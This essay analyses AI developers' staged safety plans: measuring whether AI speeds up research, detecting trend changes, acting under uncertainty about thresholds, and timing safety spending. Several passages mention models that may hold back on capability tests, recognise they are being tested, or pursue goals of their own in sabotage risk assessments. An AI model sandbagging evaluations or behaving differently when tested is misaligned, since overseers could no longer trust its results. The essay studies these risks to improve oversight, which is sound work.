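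The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years' progress at the old rate in one year. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

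Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Most of the team still settled on a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, but only for well-specified tasks, and some disagreed.

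On the cause of the acceleration, METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

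METR said its estimate could be too high because the index favours checkable tasks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes the later period look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, or because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

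Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and perhaps a decisive one for this subject. Still, a rival's board can't use the public version to tell whether its own company is on the same path, and METR said that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the full report, which would at least let a second group examine the evidence without making it public.

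The published graph can also be read differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew it with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this matched the data quite well. Earlier in the year, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the Mythos jump might have come from unusually heavy use of compute and might be temporary. The later unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay guesses that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, and this is hard to rule out from the published data.

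Measurements this imprecise are a problem for a plan with a threshold at exactly 2. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, but these methods can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

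### Evidence that progress has not sped up

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

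The two companies may simply differ, since they have different models, staff and ways of working. Outsiders can't inspect either index. But a steady index is weaker evidence than it looks. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow down without AI's help, so a constant rate could mean that AI is already making up the difference. DeepMind's explanation for Argon may well be right, but an above-trend model could also be the start of an acceleration, and one model isn't enough to tell which. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless things changed within weeks or the help hadn't raised the overall rate.

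Naam describes a gap between benchmarks and real work, with the time horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This argument is the best evidence against acceleration, but Naam notes that it uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Anthropic is also the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate on actual research work rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In one breakdown, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

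Fitting a rough curve of the kind METR uses to those two bands gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 27 hours on METR's benchmark, so Naam is right about the levels. The growth rates differ less, since the internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's trend but still fast. The same curve suggests that the 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's observation that progress at 80% was much slower than the forecasts. Neither calculation is precise, because the curve is fitted to only two bands.

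The internal figures are also biased. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks of the same length, which holds the success rate down. For a threat assumption about how much AI can do in a company's own laboratory, company data are the better guide to the level because they describe real work, which benchmark tasks may not resemble. A benchmark is better for noticing a change because its tasks stay fixed, while the work in company data keeps changing.

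### How long a change takes to detect

Some of the delay would remain even if every company published everything, because a few good results in a row can be luck. A standard statistical procedure for this problem, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954.

Suppose each release raises a capability index by *m* on average, with random variation whose standard deviation is also *m*. At some unknown point, the average gain doubles to 2*m*. The procedure then has three steps:

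1. Divide the gain from each new release by *m*, and subtract 1.5, which is halfway between the old average and the new one.
2. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total passes a chosen level.

Before the change, each release lowers the total by 0.5 on average, so it stays near zero. Afterwards, each release raises it by an average of 0.5. For example, if the first four faster releases gain 1.6*m*, 2.4*m*, 1.8*m* and 2.8*m*, the total rises to 0.1, 1.0, 1.3 and then 2.6.

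A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. There is a simple rule for the average delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the size of the change squared, divided by twice the noise squared. Here the change and the noise both equal *m*, so the information is *m*² / (2*m*²), or 0.5. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 50 releases, the delay in noticing the change is ln(50) / 0.5, or about 8 releases. Halving the noise raises the information to 2 and cuts the delay to about 2 releases.

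The rule works best when false alarms are very rare. At one false alarm per 50 releases, it overestimates the delay because it sets the alarm level at 3.9, which would produce a false alarm only about once in 300 releases. A level of 2.2 is enough for one in 50, and a closer approximation then gives a delay of about 5 releases instead of 8.

| Change in the average gain | Noise | Delay by the simple rule | Delay by the closer approximation |
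|---|---|---|---|
| *m* to 2*m* | *m* | 8 releases | 5 releases |
| *m* to 2*m* | *m*/2 | 2 releases | 2 releases |
| *m* to 1.5*m* | *m* | 31 releases | 11 releases |
| *m* to 1.5*m* | *m*/2 | 8 releases | 5 releases |

If a comparable release comes out every two months, 5 releases take ten months and 11 take almost two years. If dprkay is right that Anthropic's speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026, someone watching a single noisy index should not have expected to notice it within the year.

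The calculation assumes that the change happens all at once, that the noise in one release is independent of the noise in the next, and that the developer knows both *m* and the size of the noise in advance. The last assumption is the most doubtful. METR worries that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, and a baseline that is too low makes ordinary progress look like acceleration. If the true average gain were a quarter higher than the developer believed, false alarms would come about every 22 releases instead of every 50.

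The procedure can also mistake a single jump for a lasting change of pace. One release that gains 4*m* adds 2.5 to the total and sets off the alarm by itself, even if every later release returns to the old average. The disagreement about Mythos is essentially over whether it was a jump or a change of pace, and only later models could resolve it. The procedure can also miss a real speedup. If a company releases models twice as often, with the same gain each time, the total stays near zero. Measuring the gain per month instead of per release avoids this.

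Accepting more false alarms also shortens the delay. At one false alarm per 10 releases, the average delay for a doubling falls to between 2 and 3 releases. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one stopped a training run, but reasonable if each one only made three people spend a week checking the data. Reducing the noise is better still, because it gives the developer a faster warning without more false alarms. Unreleased models and intermediate versions provide extra readings, but readings from the same faulty benchmark share its errors.

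### Choosing indicators that can give a warning

Climate change planners have the same difficulty. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, found that some indicators cannot give a timely signal, however relevant they are to the decision. Planners fear extreme floods, for example, but these are so rare and variable that a real change in their frequency could take decades to detect. Catastrophes caused by AI would be equally useless as an indicator.

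A developer can use the CUSUM rule to compare candidate indicators before choosing one. For each, the developer estimates how much the indicator would move if the assumption failed, divides that by the noise, squares the result and multiplies it by the number of readings a month. An indicator read every two months, with noise as large as the expected change, scores 0.5. One read monthly with half that noise scores 4, so it should give a warning about eight times as fast.

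By this measure, agents' success rate on real research tasks looks like a promising indicator. If a company graded 1,000 such tasks a month, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 points a month on average, so a clear change in that pace should show within a few months. To keep the figures comparable, the company would have to test every model on the same fixed sample of tasks, as well as grading the changing mix that researchers give to agents.

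A precise indicator can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily agent use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. A company can measure this daily with almost no noise, but it is a measure of spending, which might rise because of a new habit or a more wasteful agent. It is useful as an early hint, because heavier use should come before faster progress, but it shouldn't be able to set off a trigger alone.

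Industry totals can show an acceleration that disappears when the figures are split by company. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

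A developer should also test an indicator on past data before relying on it. It can start with the scores it had in October 2025, add later scores in the order they arrived, and see when the indicator would have triggered. If that date leaves less time than the response needs, the indicator is too slow. When no indicator is fast enough, the developer has to set its buffers for the faster rate of growth from the start.

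## What should a plan do when it cannot tell whether a trigger has been reached?

Even with a well-chosen indicator, a developer will sometimes be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, and carrying on as before is still a decision. How sure the developer needs to be before acting depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed crossing.

### The decision rule

Let *q* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer acts and the model hasn't crossed it, the developer loses C_f, the cost of acting needlessly. If the developer does nothing and the model has crossed it, the loss is C_m, the cost of failing to act. (C_m is the harm minus the price of the safeguards, because a developer that acts correctly still pays for them.) On average, acting loses (1 − q) × C_f and doing nothing loses q × C_m, so acting is the better choice when:

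q > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should act when the probability that the trigger has been reached is above 50%. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should act when that probability is above 1/51, or about 2%.

Getting the probability below 2% takes very good evidence. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% probability that a new model is over the threshold, and the model scores low on their test. Nine in ten models below the threshold would score that low, but so would one in ten above it, because the testers failed to get the model's best performance or because the model held back. The low score cuts the probability to 2.7%, which is still above 2%, so the developer should act. If three in ten models above the threshold could score that low, the probability falls only to 7.7%. A second test as good as the first would bring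 2.7% down to 0.3%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other.

The developer can also choose among several responses. Suppose a miss would cause a loss of 100 units and any of three responses would prevent it. Extra monitoring would cause a loss of 1 unit, a restricted release 10, and a halt to development 100. Under the rule, the developer should add monitoring when the probability that the trigger has been reached is above 1%, restrict the release above 9%, and halt development above 50%. At 5%, the developer should only add monitoring. If a plan has only one response, especially a drastic one, people have to argue about whether the trigger has been reached when a smaller precaution would be enough for now.

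Anthropic has used this kind of graded response. In October 2024, it turned its original threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic also says it may be sensible to supplement the threshold for automated research with earlier or more easily measured ones that require lighter safeguards.

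### Disputed costs and false alarms

People who agree about *q* may still disagree about the costs. Suppose biology filters would cost a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue 1% of its sales, or $20 million, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion in damage. A model that crosses the threshold only makes a catastrophe more likely, and nobody knows by how much.

| Added yearly chance of catastrophe without the filters | Cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
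|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | 50% |

I think informed people might reasonably give any of the three figures in the first column, which is a serious problem for a rule that depends on them.

A false alarm harms the developer, but most of the harm from a missed trigger falls on the public. A developer that counts only its own losses will want much stronger proof that a trigger has been reached than the public would. Before any model is near the threshold, it helps to agree on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and to give someone outside the company a say in that number.

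False alarms also do harm. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each with a 5% chance of being over the threshold. Under the 2% rule, it activates its safeguards all four times, with an 81% chance that none of the activations was needed. After a few years of this, staff and customers may stop taking the warnings seriously.

The rule can account for this effect by raising C_f. Suppose C_f is 1, C_m is 50, and each false alarm makes people 2 percentage points less likely to heed a real one later. That adds 2% of 50, or 1, to C_f, so the developer should now act at a probability of 3.8% instead of 2%. If each false alarm reduced compliance by 20 points, the threshold would be 18%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI developers, so the objection could be minor or decisive.

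It is also hard to tell which alarms were false. If nobody builds a weapon after a developer adds a filter, the filter may have stopped an attacker, or there may have been no attacker. Critics can then call any activation an overreaction. A developer can limit the damage from a false alarm by choosing a first response that uses few resources and setting a date on which it will either confirm the danger or withdraw the safeguard.

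### Who has to prove what

Safety frameworks seldom state a probability. They assign a burden of proof, which implies one.

Under the most permissive rule, the developer must act only after somebody shows that the danger is present. If that requires being 95% sure, the developer acts as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Weak testing then benefits the developer, because a team that tests less thoroughly finds less evidence of danger.

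The opposite arrangement is for the developer to show that the danger is absent. If it must be 95% sure of that, it acts whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, as though missing a real danger were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Weak tests then make it harder for the developer to avoid adding safeguards, which gives it a reason to improve its tests. Anthropic moved to this arrangement in October 2024, when it dropped tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The drawback is that once models pass nearly every test, the developer can no longer rule out the danger, so it has to activate the safeguards for every new model, including some that don't need them.

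A developer can also treat the question as open and publish its argument, covering what the model can do, which safeguards are in place and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. This suits cases in which a yes or no would be little better than a guess. But if the argument turns out to be bad, no response is required unless the plan specifies one.

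### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary activation

Anthropic used the second arrangement in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model it released under its level 3 safeguards. This was a precautionary activation, meaning that Anthropic applied a higher stage's safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had the relevant capability, though it had not shown that the model did.

The evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous was suggestive. In trials graded by biosecurity experts, it helped novices plan a biological weapon significantly better than Google search or earlier models did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID. Kaplan claimed only that the model was close enough to dangerous for the company to prefer caution.

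The decision rule supports that choice, mainly because acting imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards seven months earlier, so it did not have to invent them while holding back a finished model. It also aimed its filters at weapons that could cause something like a pandemic and let some lesser dangers through, so the model would refuse fewer legitimate questions. The harm from not acting, meanwhile, could have been very large. Kaplan contrasted the 10 or 100 people that most terrorist methods might kill with the millions who died of COVID.

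Kaplan also said that Anthropic could return to the weaker safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger ones. That is the right kind of promise, but it didn't include a date or specify a test. The policy of July 2026 still promises to maintain or improve the level 3 protections. The public record therefore never established whether Opus 4 itself had reached the trigger, though the caution may still have been necessary because later models are more capable.

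OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other software, as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it also paused some of the Astra work as a precaution, before it had confirmed the Critical level.

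The Astra precaution was much more disruptive, because it held up development of OpenAI's most valuable model. That may be why the company resolved the doubt within a month. Leaving a biology filter running disrupts little, so there is less pressure to find out whether it is necessary. A plan that relies on less disruptive precautions should schedule the follow-up tests, or they may never happen.

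### The research threshold becomes hard to rule out

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with the one for biology. It added the AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

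On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It also said that confidently ruling the level out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it published a sabotage risk report, which examines whether a model with goals of its own could do serious damage from inside the systems that use it. Anthropic had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

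Anthropic had already done a practice assessment of the models it deployed in the summer of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. The company released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. The sabotage report served much the same purpose, so publishing it anyway made the uncertain ruling matter less. This was a good solution. It worked because the main consequence of crossing this threshold was having to produce a document, and it would not work for a threshold that requires a developer to halt.

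METR reviewed the unredacted sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed mainly about the tests for misaligned behaviour. Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. A review can reasonably use that evidence, but it isn't available to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

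### METR's review of the February Risk Report

Later in February, Anthropic rewrote its policy, replacing what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. Under the new version it publishes regular Risk Reports, so the third burden of proof became its normal practice. In the first report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research.

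In May 2026 METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected to the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that the argument concentrated on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of it, and that speedup alone could contribute to the danger. METR recommended that Anthropic publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

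METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own evaluation results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists private material that METR had seen, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research.

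Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but its published reasons did not establish this. Under the second burden of proof, a failed argument would have meant that Anthropic had not ruled out the danger, and stronger safeguards would have followed. Under the third, METR expected Anthropic to correct the document. The correction is useful, and outsiders would never have found the miscounted answer if Anthropic had published only its conclusion. But a developer could keep correcting documents indefinitely without changing what it does.

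Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly complains that the August edition concedes versions of several objections without changing its conclusions. One remedy is to restore a default of treating the threshold as crossed if an outside reviewer finds that the developer's argument does not support its conclusion. The default would apply until the developer produces a better argument. This would give reviewers considerable power, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

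### "Observe or expect"

While METR was examining the February report, Anthropic changed the threshold itself.

| Version | What would meet the research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: full automation of entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
| February 2026 | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
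| April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubled rate of progress, plausibly because of AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but the doubling must also beat the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem likely |

The wording Anthropic introduced in April covers cases in which "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The doubling is relative to the rate the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible for the doubling, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". The trigger can also be reached if models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times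 the cost.

Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification. Its announcement addressed the ambiguity about researchers' productivity but did not mention that expectations now counted toward the threshold, a change that turned out to matter more. In February the company had to determine what a model could do, but from April it could also rely on a forecast about its own pace, without attributing the result to any particular model. The policy's changelog does acknowledge "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

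The sentence contains several standards of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling, but it need only be plausible that AI is responsible. In July Anthropic raised the standard for the last part. Continued progress must now seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could". Even an obvious doubling therefore no longer meets this part of the threshold without a forecast that further acceleration is likely. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which seems fair because there have been three versions in five months.

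### Meeting a threshold by forecast

In its August report, Anthropic judged that it was still short of a doubling. Zinner notes that METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The organisations disagreed about how to treat a real possibility that most of these researchers considered less likely than not. A rule requiring action once there is a 2% chance that the threshold has been crossed would have settled the disagreement in August.

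Anthropic then filed three versions of its share prospectus in about two weeks, which Zinner compares. In the original, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also said in that version that the threshold might be imminent, judging by internal estimates and expectations about future models. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

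Others read the same threshold differently that week. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, posted on 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it, without having seen the redacted evidence.

A forecast gives a company more time to act than a measurement does. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, and a company that has missed one acceleration has good reason not to wait for the next measurement. If safeguards take six months to build, a correct forecast six months ahead removes the need for a safety buffer.

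The disadvantage is that almost everything depends on judgement. The policy attaches no date or probability to "expect". Someone who thinks AI will eventually double the pace of research could therefore say that the threshold was met years ago. People ordinarily expect what they think is more likely than not, but if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a 2% chance is enough to act on. A clearer version might apply when forecasters put at least a 10% chance on a doubled rate within the next six months. People could still disagree about the forecast, but they would all be estimating the probability of the same event.

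Outsiders cannot examine this forecast because the filing does not name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the company's pace and its position under the policy.

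Even a published forecast would be hard to score, because the developer's response can change the outcome. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run to work on security. If the delay slows its progress so that it never reaches double the old rate, the forecast will look like a false alarm, even if it was right about what would have happened without the delay. A developer can reduce this problem by recording two forecasts, one for each course of action, although it will be able to check only the one for the course it takes.

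It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications. Some of the measures it links to this threshold had begun long before, including ambitious security research projects launched by April. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But the company met the threshold through expected progress, and it said the day before that its newest released model did not seem to have crossed it. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold without having a model that triggers the review.

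In its policy's strongest commitment, Anthropic promises that if it has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, it will delay development as necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Companies keep their best models private, so this evidence will rarely exist, and the commitment does not require Anthropic to delay when it is unsure about its rivals.

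## How should effort be divided between the stages?

Before planners can divide effort between stages, they need to know which resources will still be there if they wait. A developer that delays a training run to work on safety, as Anthropic has done, uses up part of a lead it could have saved for later. Its researchers' time can't be saved, because a week passes whether or not they spend it on safety.

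### What can be saved

Money is the easiest resource to save, and it can grow in the meantime, but it can also be lost. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the largest funders of AI safety have much of their wealth invested in AI. Chen asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Another comment was that such a loss might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That is reasonable if prices fall because AI has stalled, since the danger would then be less urgent too. But if a government shut down one company in favour of another, funders invested in the first would lose that money while the danger remained.

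Unused compute can't be saved for later, although a developer can reserve future capacity, or sell today's capacity to customers and keep the money. The advantage of waiting is that the supply of compute grows. The 6% figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) is the company's estimate for a single week. If computing power triples in a year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, the same share will provide three times as much compute next July.

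Researchers can't save their time for a later stage, but they can use it to build skills, make tools, or train other people. Leaders' attention is scarcest in an emergency, when the plan requires the most of it. They can't save it either, but they can come close by making decisions early. A board that agrees on a trigger and a response in a quiet month has less to argue about when the trigger fires.

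A lead over competitors lasts only until they catch up, and a developer can lose it without ever using it, for example if a rival steals its model weights. A developer might still save its lead because a month of pause should produce more safety research later, when AI does more of the work. If safety research speeds up as Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C roadmap estimates, a six-month pause would yield nearly 12 months' worth of safety research once AI research is three times as fast, and about 30 months' worth once AI research is fifteen times as fast.

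### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, asks when work on threats to humanity's survival does the most good. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger came from something else, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

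Four effects favour starting early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. People benefit for longer from skills and better organisation if they develop them at the start. Some work attracts more workers or money, and Ord thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't do all the steps at once.

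Ord concluded that people should start with work on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. Specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done early, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much, though these figures are guesses. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or which part of it matters. One example is the experiment in which novices consult a human expert, which could show that a biology threshold measures the wrong thing.

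The weakest assumption today is the amount of time available. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which seemed to leave about 25 years for a movement to grow. Ord was least sure about work that has to happen in sequence, because the business examples suggested a head start of only a couple of years. That hardly affected the plan in 2014, but for a developer that expects dangerous models in two years, it means starting all such work now.

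Ord also didn't consider that AI might do the later research itself. That possibility strengthens the case for postponing specific research, but people would first have to build tests that show whether the AI's safety research is any good. Greenblatt and Larsen think building these tests could be most of the difficulty.

### Preparing for the early scenario

Cotton-Barratt (2015), however, argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra person makes more difference. A plan might therefore put more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

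Cotton-Barratt compares a unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with one aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 ("later"). The first model assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done, so the value of one more unit is proportional to one divided by that total. This gives:

value of soon work / value of later work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / to later) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

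The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third. Multiplied together, these make work aimed at an early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though the colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely.

In the second model, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The ratio of work done so far on the two problems therefore replaces the last two ratios. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, so adding a unit to it was a smaller proportional increase. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

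The two models disagree because the first assumes that today's work attracts no further work, while the second assumes that the work keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie in between. The inputs are also uncertain, because only eight people estimated the first ratio and only five estimated each of the others. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of every input makes later work about eight times as valuable as work done soon, while using the highest makes work done soon about 150 times as valuable.

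The probabilities have changed since 2015. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends in 2035, and a ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance that AI arrives in that period rather than "later". Suppose someone now thinks AI is four times as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the 50 years after that. With the other medians unchanged, the first model gives 60 and the second gives 12, so both now favour soon work. But the other inputs have changed too. AI safety has received far more money and attention than it had in 2015, so adding more is less valuable.

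Planners can apply the same reasoning to a staged plan without settling on a date. They should identify what would be missing if the next trigger fired in six months, and put more effort into it than the odds of such an early trigger would justify on their own. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord likewise argues for planning around deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world, especially when people choose a portfolio of work together.

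### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned these considerations into a spending schedule. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Their model has one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises:

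U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here *p(t)* is the chance that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q(t)* is the chance that it goes well given how prepared the world is by then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so more preparation raises it slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

In the model, the funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so the funder gains by spreading the spending over time. Influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The model has around 40 inputs like these, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes estimating each one, and sometimes only five.

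The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

Actual spending was at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table. If the problem is hard (the bottom row) and AGI is near, the funder should spend fastest, because there will be no later chance. If the problem is hard but AGI is decades away, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

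Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The plan's value rises by 36% if the funder has six months' warning and spends 10% of its money in that time, and by 56% with a year's warning and 20% of the money. By comparison, the best schedule is usually only 5 to 15% better than spending each year's returns. On these numbers, a reliable trigger adds more value than a perfect timetable. However, no real trigger is as reliable as this alarm, and a developer that notices faster progress a year late gets little of the benefit. Cook and Corlouer were somewhat surprised to find that having an alarm means the funder should spend more beforehand.

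Cook and Corlouer consider their model's biggest weakness to be that it omits safety research the funder doesn't pay for, including the large amount that AI companies now do. The model also unrealistically assumes a single funder. If there were two, each might save its money because it expected the other to pay for early work, so the model would have to treat their decisions as a game. Finally, the model assumes that saved money is reasonably safe, but more than half of the wealth Cook and Corlouer used to estimate the starting capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

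### Where safety compute comes from

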